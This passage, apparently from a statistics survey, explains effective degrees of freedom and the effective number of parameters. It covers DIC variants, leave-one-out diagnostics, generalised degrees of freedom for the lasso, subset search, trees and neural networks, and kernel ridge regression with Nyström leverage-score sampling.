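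One remedy is to replace p_D with half the posterior variance of the deviance, often written p_V. With a weak prior and plenty of data, the deviance is roughly a constant plus a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per parameter. The variance of a chi-squared variable is twice its degrees of freedom, so half the variance of the deviance is roughly the number of parameters. *DIC slides* (2006), a set of lecture notes, calls this estimate "remarkably robust and accurate", while Vehtari and colleagues call it "notoriously unreliable".

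The linear model shows how it can go wrong. Suppose there is one parameter with prior variance 1 and one direct reading y of it with noise variance 1. Then p_D is 0.5 whatever the reading, but p_V is 0.25 + y²/4. A reading of 10, which strongly contradicts the prior, would give about 25 effective parameters in a model that has one. (p_WAIC would be about 12.6, far above the warning level of 0.4.)

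Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh propose adding p_V to the average deviance, which gives a version of DIC that doesn't use the posterior mean. In factor analysis, p_V averaged 19.0, close to the true value of 18. For mixtures with well-separated classes, the new criterion ranked the correct two-class model above a larger one in 94 to 100 per cent of data sets, against 84 to 96 per cent for WAIC. Unlike WAIC and leave-one-out, the new criterion doesn't require the likelihood to split into separate data points. They report no instability in p_V, but it reached 49.1 in the mixture simulations, where no model had more than 28 parameters.

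*DIC for Missing Data Models*, by Celeux and colleagues, compares several other definitions. One replaces the deviance at the posterior mean with the deviance of the averaged density. The resulting parameter count levels off when extra classes no longer change the fitted density. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh consider this too lenient towards large models, though γ also leaves out parameters that the data can't constrain.

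### Leave-one-out in current practice

Software now often reports these counts together. *ELISA* (2026), a toolkit for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra, computes both WAIC and leave-one-out with their effective parameter counts, and its documentation recommends leave-one-out when the Pareto-k values are acceptable.

The Pareto-k values often aren't acceptable for every data point. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for astrophysical model comparison using gravitational-wave background data* (2026) compares explanations of a signal measured in five frequency bins. Several models had a Pareto-k above 0.7 in the first bin, so the researchers refitted the models instead. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI agents, the effective number of parameters was far below the nominal number of coefficients, and only 21 of the 29,923 observations had a Pareto-k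 above 0.7. According to the paper, if one observation is the only source of information about a coefficient, deleting it sends that coefficient back to its prior, and reweighting the draws can't easily reproduce that change. For such observations the researchers used moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws before weighting them.

Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested these methods on 37 combinations of models and data sets, with 100 runs of each. They conclude that the reweighting method is trustworthy only if every Pareto-k is below 0.7, and that moment matching is useful as a check but not as an estimator. By that standard, a different method is needed even if only 21 of 29,923 observations miss the threshold.

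Refitting can also be inaccurate, even though researchers usually treat it as exact. If the omitted point is an outlier, only a few draws from the refitted posterior may give it any appreciable probability, and the average then depends on whether the sampler found those draws. Vehtari and Bockting found such failures, but could detect them with an error estimate computed from the same draws. Mixture importance sampling was accurate in more of their experiments than reweighting. It needs one extra run of the sampler, which draws from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors.

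They also point out a flaw in how loo, the standard software package for reweighting, reports its accuracy. It combines the errors for individual data points as if they were independent, but the errors all come from the same draws and tend to be positively correlated. The reported error is therefore too small for the total, and also for p_loo, which is calculated from that total.

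## Does it still count parameters when the fitting method is not linear?

Many fitting methods, such as decision trees or trying every subset of the features and keeping the best one, have neither a hat matrix nor a posterior to sample from. Efron's degrees of freedom still apply, because their definition uses only the covariance between each response and its fitted value. But this covariance is over repeated draws of the noise, and a researcher usually has one data set. In 1998 Jianming Ye proposed estimating the covariance by changing the responses slightly and refitting.

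### Sensitivity to the responses

Ye's generalised degrees of freedom measure how closely each fitted value follows its own response. With f_i again the true mean of response i,

GDF = Σ ∂E(ŷ_i)/∂f_i.

For Gaussian noise this equals Efron's quantity. E(ŷ_i) is an average over all possible data sets, weighted by their probability density, and f_i enters only through the density of y_i. The derivative of the logarithm of that density with respect to f_i is (y_i − f_i)/σ², so

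∂E(ŷ_i)/∂f_i = E[ŷ_i(y_i − f_i)]/σ² = Cov(y_i, ŷ_i)/σ².

This holds even for a method whose fitted values jump when the data change. If they change continuously (and meet a mild technical condition), the derivative can move inside the average, which gives a formula that Charles Stein published in 1981:

df = E[Σ ∂ŷ_i/∂y_i].

The sum in brackets depends only on the observed data, so it gives an unbiased estimate without knowledge of the true means. In ridge regression, the sum is γ.

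Ye's algorithm needs no formula for the fit. It adds a small random number to every response, refits the model, and records the fitted values. After many repetitions, it regresses each data point's fitted values on its perturbed responses and adds up the n slopes. *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (Wahba, 2013) describes a related method due to Didier Girard and Mike Hutchinson, which multiplies each perturbation by the change in the same point's fitted value and adds up the products. If the perturbations have variance 1, the sum estimates the trace of the hat matrix. Wahba also extends the method to nonlinear problems, but warns that the size of the perturbations must be chosen carefully.

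Every perturbation requires a new fit. *Global q-dependent inverse transforms of intensity autocorrelation data* (2025) uses Ye's algorithm to choose a penalty for scattering measurements, and notes that this can require an extremely large amount of computation.

### The lasso

The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters. It minimises

½‖y − Φw‖² + t Σ|w_j|,

where t is the strength of the penalty. Unlike ridge regression, it sets some parameters to exactly zero, so it also selects features. One would expect the selection to cost extra degrees of freedom, because the data determine which features stay. But Zou and colleagues proved in 2007 that for Gaussian noise and a fixed t, the degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients.

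The proof is short when the columns of Φ are perpendicular and have length one. The least-squares coefficients z_j are then independent, each with variance σ². The lasso moves each z_j towards zero by t, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than t in absolute value. The lasso coefficient is therefore a continuous function of z_j, with slope 1 where it is nonzero and slope 0 where it is zero. By Stein's formula, the degrees of freedom are the expected number of nonzero coefficients.

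*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) explains that shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by selection. Suppose there are 100 such features, none of them has any effect, and σ and t are both 1. On average, 31.7 coefficients exceed the threshold. Because these are the largest, their squares add up to 80.1 on average, out of an expected total of 100. Keeping them at full size would therefore use 80.1 degrees of freedom. Moving each one towards zero by 1 removes 48.4 and leaves 31.7, the average number of coefficients kept.

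### What searching costs

Best subset selection does keep them at full size. It penalises the number of non-zero coefficients and fits the chosen ones by least squares. With perpendicular features, it keeps every z_j above a threshold t and discards the rest, so in the example it uses 80.1 degrees of freedom for 31.7 coefficients. Tibshirani calls the difference of 48.4 the search degrees of freedom. For true coefficients β_j, the general formula is

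(t/σ) Σ [g((t − β_j)/σ) + g((t + β_j)/σ)],

where g is the standard normal density. The terms come from jumps. When z_j crosses the threshold, the estimate jumps from 0 to t, and Tibshirani extends Stein's formula to include the size of each jump times the probability density of the data at that point.

These jumps can make Ye's algorithm undercount the effective parameters. Between jumps, the fit is ordinary least squares on a fixed set of features, so the slopes add up to the number of features chosen. If the perturbations are too small to change the selection, the estimate would therefore include none of the extra effective parameters that come from searching for those features.

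The degrees of freedom added by the search also depend on the true coefficients. Suppose ten of the 100 coefficients are 8 and the others are zero, with σ still 1. When the threshold keeps ten features on average, the search adds almost no degrees of freedom, because the same ten are selected every time. When it keeps five, noise determines which of the ten strong features are selected, and the search adds more than 30 degrees of freedom. If all 100 coefficients are 8 and the threshold is also 8, the method keeps 50 features and uses 369 degrees of freedom, although there are only 100 responses.

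No exact formula is available for correlated features. In a simulation with 20 data points and ten correlated features, Tibshirani found that subsets averaging slightly under three features used about nine degrees of freedom.

Fitting a decision tree also involves a search. A regression tree splits the data at a cutpoint on one input, splits the parts again, and predicts the average response in each final group, or leaf. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, estimated the degrees of freedom of regression trees by simulation with 100 data points.

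| Leaves | 1 input | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 48.5 |

Fitting a tree with two leaves means estimating two averages, but also choosing the cutpoint from about a hundred candidates per input. Ignoring this search when counting parameters leads to poor choices of model. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, a relative of decision trees, use GCV to decide how many pieces to keep, and the standard software counts each bend in the curve as a fixed two or three degrees of freedom. Wang and colleagues found that this number differed from the actual degrees of freedom. Correcting it improved predictions, especially with many inputs, although choosing the number by cross-validation did slightly better.

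Random forests average many trees, each of which considers only a few randomly drawn features at every split. Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, analysed a simpler method that adds k features one at a time, each the best of a random handful, and averages over many runs. If the handful is a single feature, the average is the full least-squares fit multiplied by k/p, where p is the number of features. All p coefficients are then non-zero, but the fit has only k degrees of freedom. Larger handfuls usually give more degrees of freedom, but not always. If exactly k features matter and their effects are strong, considering every feature at each step finds them every time. Random handfuls sometimes omit them, so the averaged fit can have more degrees of freedom than the fit without randomness.

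### The best of two

*Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2017) shows that counting parameters can fail with only two responses. Suppose y₁ and y₂ have noise of variance 1, and the model must estimate one of their means and set the other to zero. It estimates the mean of whichever response is larger in absolute value, because that gives the better fit. We might expect between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, because the model has one free parameter plus a choice between two options, while the unrestricted model has two parameters.

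This is right if both true means are zero. By Ye's result for data with no signal, the degrees of freedom are then the expected value of the larger of two squared standard normal variables, which is 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64.

Now suppose both true means equal a large number A. The model can only predict points on the two axes, and the data lie near (A, A), which is equally far from both. If y₁ is slightly larger than y₂, the nearest possible prediction is (y₁, 0), and if y₂ is slightly larger, it is (0, y₂). A tiny change in the noise can therefore move the prediction by about 1.4A.

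To calculate the degrees of freedom, write M for the larger of the two noise values. The model fits the response that contains M, so its fitted value is A + M, and the other fitted value is zero. The summed covariance is the average of M(A + M), which is A times the average of M plus the average of M². These averages are 1/√π, or 0.564, and 1. For large A,

df ≈ 1 + 0.564A.

The 1 in the formula counts the single fitted parameter, and the rest comes from switching. The degrees of freedom reach 7 when A is about 10.6, and they have no upper limit. Janson and colleagues simulated the fit 100,000 times with A = 10,000 and estimated 5,630 degrees of freedom, with a standard error of 26, in agreement with the formula.

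Other non-convex models behave the same way. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the cross does not. For every closed set that isn't convex, some point outside it has two or more nearest points in the set. Janson and colleagues put the true means at such a point and let the noise shrink. The prediction still switches between distant points, so its covariance with the noise falls only in proportion to σ. The definition divides this covariance by σ², so the degrees of freedom grow without limit.

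They also tried a more ordinary problem, with 50 data points and 15 features that all had some effect. For several subset sizes, best-subset regression had more than 15 degrees of freedom, although the regression on all 15 features has exactly 15. They generated a few data designs before finding one where the excess was large, so the example shows that this can happen in a realistic regression but not how often.

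### Can a stronger penalty raise the degrees of freedom?

A penalty raises the training error, so it can help only by lowering the optimism. For some methods, however, a stronger penalty raises the optimism too. Kaufman and Rosset (2018), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, show that this can happen even when the model's set of possible predictions is convex.

In one example, the first response is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the second is always 2. One model can predict any point in the disc of radius 1 around the origin. A more restricted model can predict only points on the horizontal line from −1 to 1 through the disc's centre. The restricted model fits the first response exactly, so it has one degree of freedom. The less restricted model predicts the nearest point on the disc's top edge. That point moves less than half as far as the first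 response does, so this model has only about 0.47 degrees of freedom.

The lasso has the same problem. As the penalty weakens, the lasso can drop a feature that correlated features have replaced. Kaufman and Rosset constructed a regression with three features and 1,001 data points in which a penalty of 0.5 gives more degrees of freedom than a penalty of 0.1. The stronger penalty gives both higher training error and higher optimism, so it predicts worse on average.

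Kaufman and Rosset's counterexample for ridge regression uses the constrained form, which minimises the squared error subject to a fixed limit on ‖w‖², and it needs responses with unequal noise variances. In the example, the optimism rises and then falls as the limit is relaxed. The counterexample doesn't apply to the penalised form, which leads to γ. In that form γ always falls as the penalty grows, and Kaufman and Rosset prove that the optimism also falls, even when the noise variances are unequal.

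For any one data set, each penalty gives the same fit as some limit. But that limit changes with the data, so over repeated draws of the noise, a fixed penalty and a fixed limit are different methods with different covariances.

Two of their theorems give conditions under which restricting a model doesn't increase its degrees of freedom. The first covers symmetric linear smoothers, which multiply the responses by a fixed symmetric matrix, as penalised ridge regression and smoothing splines do. If the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance, a more restricted smoother never has more degrees of freedom than a less restricted one of the same family. The second says that a linear regression with a convex constraint never has more degrees of freedom than the same regression without it. Tightening a convex constraint can still increase the degrees of freedom, but it can't push them above the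 number of features, whereas best subset selection can.

### Small neural networks

When a neural network predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the responses can only be 0 or 1, so adding a small number to one makes no sense. *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom* (2016) notes that perturbing all the data at once therefore isn't feasible. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel flip a tenth of the labels at a time, refit the network, and continue until they have flipped every label once. After many rounds, they regress each observation's predicted probability on its label and add up the slopes.

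The experiments compare this sensitivity count with a cross-validation count, which is the log-likelihood on the training data minus the log-likelihood when each tenth of the data is predicted by a network trained on the rest. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. The runs below used 200 data points with eight continuous inputs and random labels, so there was no pattern to learn.

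| Hidden neurons | Weights | Sensitivity, decay 0.01 | Cross-validation, decay 0.01 | Sensitivity, decay 0.1 | Cross-validation, decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 36 | 56 | 27 | 32 |
| 5 | 51 | 99 | 228 | 71 | 92 |
| 10 | 101 | 178 | 404 | 116 | 149 |

All the sensitivity counts are higher than the number of weights. This is probably because training searches for a useful direction among the inputs for each hidden neuron, and the search fits noise, as it does with trees. The sensitivity count can be at most 200, one for each label, so a count of 178 means that the largest network had nearly memorised the random labels. The cross-validation count has no maximum, because one confident wrong prediction can greatly lower the log-likelihood.

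The counts are very different with two binary inputs. These have only four possible combinations, so the network can make at most four different predictions. At the weaker decay, the sensitivity count was 3.7 for networks with 9, 21 and 41 weights, and the cross-validation count was 3.2.

The sensitivity and cross-validation counts were usually closer when a network of the same form had generated the labels. They also agreed on real data when the model was good. Zhou and Landsittel used a network with ten hidden neurons and a weight decay of 0.01 to predict low birth weight in 189 births. The model with the best cross-validation score used the mother's weight and her history of premature labour. Its sensitivity count was 9.3 and its cross-validation count was 8.8. With all eight predictors, the counts were 125 and 270.

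With no predictors, they were 0.9 and 0.0. The zero is probably an artefact, because the researchers gave each tenth of the data nearly the same share of low-weight births, so the average of the other nine tenths predicted each tenth as well as the overall average did.

Zhou and Landsittel conclude that the sensitivity count is more robust, because it doesn't assume that the likelihood is correct. It is also steadier. For the largest network in the table, its standard error was about 1, against 57 for the cross-validation count. That doesn't necessarily make it better, and the two counts measure different things. The sensitivity count corresponds to the gap in squared error on new labels at the same inputs, and the cross-validation count to the gap in log-likelihood on new data points. A network that memorises random labels makes very poor predictions, and the cross-validation count of 404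 reflects this. The sensitivity count also takes a lot of computation. In one setting with 200 data points, flipping one label at a time required two million fits of a tiny network.

### Is "number of parameters" the wrong name?

Janson and colleagues call the name "effective degrees of freedom" a flawed metaphor. The number can rise when the model shrinks, so it can't measure the model's size. It can't measure how closely the model follows the data either, because a larger model always fits the training data at least as closely as a smaller model contained in it.

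The best-of-two example with A = 10 supports them. The restricted model has 6.6 degrees of freedom and the unrestricted model has 2. Yet the unrestricted model reproduces both responses exactly, while the restricted model has an expected training error of 89.7, summed over the two responses. The restricted model fits badly because it estimates one of the two means as zero when both are 10, and the noise determines which one.

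The effective number of parameters still measures optimism exactly in the same example. The restricted model's expected error on fresh responses is 103.0, which is 13.3 above its training error. Allowing for rounding, that gap is twice the model's effective number of parameters, 6.6. The optimism theorem holds for any fitting method, so the counterexamples don't affect it.

The result about unlimited degrees of freedom is less alarming than it sounds, because it holds as the noise goes to zero, and the optimism, which is proportional to σ² times the degrees of freedom, also goes to zero.

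Kaufman and Rosset mention an alternative from machine learning, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the size of a set of models and never falls when the set grows. But its worst-case bounds are often very loose, and it does not account for the fitting method or the true distribution of the data.

Calling the degrees of freedom the "effective number of parameters" does little harm for ridge regression, because none of the counterexamples apply to it. For methods that search over features, the degrees of freedom depend on the unknown true means of the responses, so an estimate from one data set can be far off. An estimate above the number of available features usually means that noise determines which features the model keeps.

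## How much data does a model with infinitely many features need?

In ridge regression γ doesn't depend on the responses, so we can work out how many parameters a data set will support before anyone measures a response. This works even for a model with infinitely many features, because ridge regression never has to list them. The posterior mean (ΦᵀΦ + ρI)⁻¹Φᵀy also equals Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + ρI)⁻¹y, by the identity behind the formula γ = trace(K(K + ρI)⁻¹). If φ(x) is the column of features at an input x, the prediction there is

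a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_nK(x, x_n), where a = (K + ρI)⁻¹y.

The function K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is the kernel, and the matrix K holds its values for all pairs of data points. The features enter the calculation only through these inner products, so computing the kernel is enough to fit the model. This method is called kernel ridge regression. For inputs made of two numbers, the kernel (xᵀx′ + 1)² gives the same fit as six features: a constant, the two numbers, their squares and their product, some of them multiplied by √2. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), corresponds to infinitely many features.

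Singh and Vijaykumar (2023), in *Kernel Ridge Regression Inference with Applications to Preference Data*, apply the method to students in Boston who rank 25 high schools. There are 25! possible rankings, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵, far too many for a regression with one indicator per ranking. Their kernel is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of schools that two students put in opposite order. It equals 0.37 for two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbouring schools and is practically zero for a ranking and its reverse. From the kernel's eigenvalues for the actual students, they conclude that there are effectively about 25 types of preference.

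A Gaussian prior on the parameters of such a model gives a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′ is K(x, x′)/α, and the kernel ridge prediction is the posterior mean.

### Averaging over the inputs

γ belongs to one data set. To see how it grows with n, we need a version that depends only on where the inputs come from. Suppose they are independent draws from some distribution, and average the matrix φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over that distribution. With infinitely many features the result is an infinite matrix, which mathematicians call an operator. Its eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … add up to the average of K(x, x). If the kernel is bounded this total is finite, so the eigenvalues must fall towards zero.

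ΦᵀΦ is a sum of n terms of the form φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, so for large n its leading eigenvalues are close to nμ_i. Write τ = ρ/n for the penalty per data point. The factor n then cancels from each shrinkage factor, and γ is approximately

N(τ) = Σ μ_i/(μ_i + τ).

The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite, because each term is at most μ_i/τ.

If the eigenvalues fall as a power, μ_i = i^(−p) with p > 1, then μ_i is larger than τ when i < τ^(−1/p). Roughly that many directions count, so N(τ) grows as τ^(−1/p) as τ shrinks. For p = 2, N(τ) is about 15 at τ = 0.01 and 157 at τ = 0.0001, so making the penalty a hundred times weaker gives only about ten times as many effective parameters.

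### Balancing noise against shrinkage

Let the responses come from a function with parameters w, plus noise of variance σ². Even a perfect model would have an error of σ² on new inputs, so we study the excess error above σ².

Part of the excess comes from noise in the responses. The noise variances of the n fitted values add up to at most σ²γ, so their average is at most about σ²N(τ)/n. New inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the same estimate applies to them when n is large.

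Shrinkage contributes the rest. Along direction i the fit keeps a fraction μ_i/(μ_i + τ) of the true coordinate w_i and misses the remaining τ/(μ_i + τ). An error of size u along that direction adds μ_iu² to the average squared error, so the squared bias is

Σ μ_iτ²w_i²/(μ_i + τ)² ≤ τ‖w‖²/4,

since μτ/(μ + τ)² is never more than 1/4. The fit gets the weak directions almost entirely wrong, but these barely affect the predictions. The bound requires ‖w‖ to be finite, which is a real restriction when there are infinitely many parameters.

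A weaker penalty reduces the bias but lets in more noise. Ignoring constants, the bias τ equals the noise τ^(−1/p)/n when τ = n^(−p/(p+1)), and the excess error is then of the same order. For p = 2, the rate is n^(−2/3). With 1,000 data points, the penalty is 0.01 and the model has about 15 effective parameters. With a million, the penalty is 0.0001 and the model has about 157. This thousandfold increase in data makes the error about a hundred times lower.

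| Eigenvalue decay p | Penalty τ at n = 1,000,000 | N(τ) | Factor by which 100 times the data lowers the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.00025 | 607 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 157 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.000016 | 17 | 40 |

In a model with a fixed, finite number of features, the excess error is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times the data. In a model with infinitely many features and p = 2, the same reduction takes about 32 times the data.

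### What has been proved

The outline above treats ΦᵀΦ/n as if it equalled its average. Zhang's *Effective Dimension and Generalization of Kernel Learning* (2002) deals with the difference, and *Learning bounds for kernel regression using effective data dimensionality* (2005) gives a fuller account. The 2002 paper assumes independent data, bounded features, and a loss whose second derivative lies between two positive constants. Its main examples minimise the training error within a bounded convex set of functions, so τ is a quantity in the proof and can be set to whatever value gives the best bound.

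Zhang proved that the excess error is at most of order 1/√n for any bounded kernel, provided the set has a bounded diameter. The proof uses the bound N(τ) ≤ (Σμ_i)/τ on the effective number of parameters at penalty τ. When τ is of order 1/√n, N(τ) is at most of order √n, or roughly a thousand for a million data points, so N(τ)/n and τ are both at most of order 1/√n.

Many kernels do much better. For smoothing splines that penalise the m-th derivative, the eigenvalues fall as i^(−2m), and Zhang obtained the rate n^(−2m/(2m+1)), which matches a known lower limit for any method. The kernel exp(xx′), for inputs between −1 and 1, is an extreme case. Its features are the powers of x, with the i-th power divided by √(i!), so the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i. If we count the first ten features in full and bound the rest by the sum of their squared sizes divided by τ, we get N(τ) ≤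 10.3 when the penalty τ is one millionth. At that penalty, the model behaves like a polynomial of about the ninth degree, even though it has infinitely many features.

In 2007, Caponnetto and De Vito, in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, proved sharper results for kernel ridge regression itself. They assume that the kernel is bounded, that some function in the model attains the lowest possible error within it, and that the noise has thin tails, as Gaussian noise does. The eigenvalues must lie between two constant multiples of i^(−p). The last assumption concerns the true parameters and uses a number c between 1 and 2:

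Σ w_i²/μ_i^(c−1) ≤ R.

If c = 1, this only limits ‖w‖². A larger c also requires the true function to depend little on the weak directions. The condition bounds the squared bias by Rτᶜ, and balancing that against N(τ)/n gives an excess error of order n^(−pc/(pc+1)). For p = 2, raising c from 1 to 2 improves the rate from n^(−2/3) to n^(−4/5), which is about six times smaller at a million data points. Raising c above 2 doesn't improve ridge regression's rate further, because the squared bias along any well-measured direction is about τ²w_i²/μ_i and can't fall faster than τ² as τ shrinks.

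These rates are optimal in the minimax sense. For any method and any sample size, there is a distribution satisfying the assumptions on which the method does no better than a constant multiple of n^(−pc/(pc+1)). This lower bound requires responses with finitely many components. For c = 1, Caponnetto and De Vito's upper bound has an extra logarithm, (log n/n)^(p/(p+1)), so in that case they proved optimality only up to a logarithmic factor.

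The worst distribution in this argument can change with n, so the bound is less relevant to someone who keeps collecting data from one source. Caponnetto and De Vito therefore proved another lower bound. For any method, there is a fixed distribution on which the expected error, at infinitely many sample sizes, is at least a constant multiple of the same rate with p replaced by any slightly larger number.

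The bound's constants are large. It requires the number of data points to exceed a multiple of N(τ)/τ, so that ΦᵀΦ/n is close to its average in every direction that matters. At c = 1 the balancing penalty satisfies this condition only up to a constant, which is why the logarithm appears. For 95 per cent confidence the multiple is about 1,470 times the kernel's upper bound. In the example with p = 2 and τ = 0.01, the theorem then applies only above about 3.7 million data points, whereas the natural number for that penalty would be 1,000 by the reasoning in the outline. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but its constants are too large for it to be useful as an error bar.

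Sutherland (2017), in *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)*, found that the proof's bound on N(τ) depended wrongly on p and on the constant β in μ_i ≤ βi^(−p). For example, if μ_i = βi^(−p) with p = 2, β = 0.01 and τ = 0.0001, the original formula gives an upper limit of 2, but N(τ) is 15.2. Sutherland supplied a correct bound and showed that the main theorem still holds, because its rate depends only on how N(τ) grows as τ shrinks.

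In *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least Squares Regression*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel also derived optimal rates from the eigenvalues. They found that the rates don't depend on the exponent of the penalty, so squaring the size of the parameters, as ridge regression does, has no special statistical advantage.

A confidence band can need a weaker penalty than the one with the lowest error. At the lowest-error penalty, the bias is about as large as the noise, so a band that allows only for noise will tend to miss the true function. Singh and Vijaykumar use a slightly weaker penalty, which adds a little noise but makes the bias negligible.

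### The dimension of the inputs

The decay exponent p usually depends on d, the number of coordinates in each input. For Matérn kernels, a standard family with a smoothness parameter ν, *Fast Statistical Leverage Score Approximation in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Chen and Yang, 2021) gives the effective number at the best penalty as order n^(d/(2ν+2d)). This is n^(1/(p+1)) with p = 1 + 2ν/d. Ignoring constants, a million data points with ν = 1.5 give about 16 effective parameters when d = 1 and about 400 when d = 10. As d grows further, the number approaches Zhang's worst case of √n.

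The curse of dimensionality is the rapid growth in the amount of data needed as inputs gain coordinates. The error rate here never gets worse than 1/√n, partly because the model's assumptions become stricter as the dimension d grows. A function in the Matérn model must have about ν + d/2 derivatives with finite average square. For ν = 3/2, that is 2 derivatives when d = 1 and 6.5 when d = 10. A function with only two such derivatives in ten dimensions generally lies outside the model, so the rate doesn't apply to it.

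Real inputs often vary in fewer ways than they have coordinates. Photographs of one object from different angles have thousands of pixels but may depend on only two or three numbers. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) says that kernel regression is one of the methods whose data requirement can depend on this smaller, intrinsic dimension, and that no general theory of such methods exists yet. N(τ) accounts for intrinsic dimension automatically, because the eigenvalues μ_i depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the kernel.

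### Sharing γ among the data points

Kernel ridge regression computes n coefficients, one per data point. Zhang concluded from the √n limit that it should be possible to do much less computation, because the effective number of parameters is far smaller than n. In the exact method, K has n² entries, which take up about eight terabytes for a million data points, and solving for the coefficients takes time proportional to n³.

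We can use the leverages of the data points, which add up to γ, to decide which points to keep. In *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees*, El Alaoui and Mahoney (2014) call these the ridge leverage scores of the kernel matrix. A point with many close neighbours has a low score.

El Alaoui and Mahoney illustrate this with 500 points on the interval from 0 to 1, crowded near the ends and sparse in the middle. The few points in the middle have by far the highest scores. Their kernel treats the interval as a loop, so evenly spaced points would all have the same score.

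### The Nyström method

The Nyström method computes only some columns of K. Choose q data points, let C be the n by q matrix of the corresponding columns, and let W be the q by q block of kernel values among the chosen points. Then replace K with

L = CW⁻¹Cᵀ.

This is the kernel matrix of a model with just q features, so the regression takes memory proportional to nq and time proportional to nq².

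An earlier theorem by Francis Bach showed that if one picks the columns uniformly at random, it is enough to take a number proportional to n times the largest leverage score. That can be close to n if even one point is isolated. El Alaoui and Mahoney sample with probabilities proportional to the scores, so the sufficient number depends on their sum. They prove that if

q ≥ 8(γ′ + 1/6) log(n/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the squared error of the fitted values, measured against the true means, is at most (1 + 2ε)² times that of the exact fit. Here γ′ is the effective number at the smaller penalty ερ, where ε is the accuracy one wants. If the sampling probabilities are too low by some factor, dividing γ′ by that factor makes up for it.

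In the example with p = 2 and a million data points, setting ε = 0.1 allows an error up to 1.44 times the exact one. With that ε and δ = 0.05, γ′ is about 496 and the theorem requires about 67,000 columns. That is only 7 per cent of K, but far more than the 157 effective parameters. The experiments suggest that far fewer columns are often enough. The table shows five of the eleven experiments.

| Data | Kernel | n | γ | n × largest score | Columns drawn | Error relative to exact fit |
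|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | Bernoulli | 500 | 24 | 500 | 2γ | 1.01 |
| Robot arm, version fm | linear | 2,000 | 31 | 2,000 | 2γ | 0.99 |
| Robot arm, version fm | Gaussian | 2,000 | 142 | 1,897 | γ | 1.00 |
| Robot arm, version nh | Gaussian | 2,000 | 1,337 | 1,997 | γ | 0.99 |
| Gas sensors, batch 2 | Gaussian | 1,244 | 1,135 | 1,244 | γ | 1.56 |

The second row is less impressive than it looks, because the robot-arm data have 32 features, which limits γ to at most 32 for a linear kernel. The Gaussian kernel in the third row is a better test. In the last row, γ is 91 per cent of n, so the data contain little redundancy, and drawing γ columns raised the error by more than half.

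The theorem also requires ρ to be at least four times the largest eigenvalue of K. Every shrinkage factor is then at most 1/5, so the model discards at least 80 per cent of even its strongest signal, which few users would want. El Alaoui and Mahoney note that this condition is unnecessary if one adds ερ to the diagonal of W before inverting it, with the columns suitably rescaled.

### Finding the scores cheaply

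Computing the leverage scores exactly takes as long as solving the original problem. El Alaoui and Mahoney approximate them from a preliminary sample of columns. Chen and Yang give a worst-case time of n³/γ² for this step, compared with nγ² for the regression that follows. With a million data points and a γ of 157, approximating the scores would take over a thousand times longer than the regression in the worst case. Later algorithms that alternate between estimating scores and sampling columns reduced the time to about nγ².

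*Analysis of Nyström Method with Sequential Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (Calandriello, Lazaric and Valko, 2016) covers data that arrive one point at a time. A point's score becomes outdated when a similar point arrives, because the two points then jointly determine the prediction. The paper's algorithm, INK-Estimate, stores a small set of columns, uses them to update the scores, and randomly discards points it no longer needs. It reads the data once, and the memory for the sample is set in advance according to γ and the desired accuracy. The guarantees require no minimum penalty and hold at every step, so a user can stop at any time.

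Chen and Yang avoid the matrix calculation altogether for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. In large samples, the score of a point depends mainly on the density of the data around it. For a Matérn kernel it is proportional to

(τ/density)^(2ν/(2ν+d)),

up to a maximum. With ν = 1.5 and d = 1, a point in a region with one sixteenth of the density has eight times the score. Estimating the density and applying this formula takes time roughly proportional to n. The formula relies on a large sample and a smooth density, while the algebraic methods work for any kernel matrix.

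El Alaoui and Mahoney asked whether fewer than about γ columns could be enough. Fernández and colleagues answered a version of this question with a lower bound on how many entries of K a program must read. In their data, half the points have a certain number of identical copies and the other half have twice as many. When every response is 1, a point's regression coefficient is 1/(copies + ρ), so an accurate solution reveals which group the point belongs to. A program has to compare the point with about γ/ε others to determine its group. This result concerns accurate coefficients, and they leave open whether accurate predictions need as many entries.

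### Information gain

When a program chooses its own inputs, its performance depends on how much each new reading teaches it. The relevant total is the mutual information I, which bandit researchers call the information gain:

I = ½ Σ log(1 + λ_i/α).

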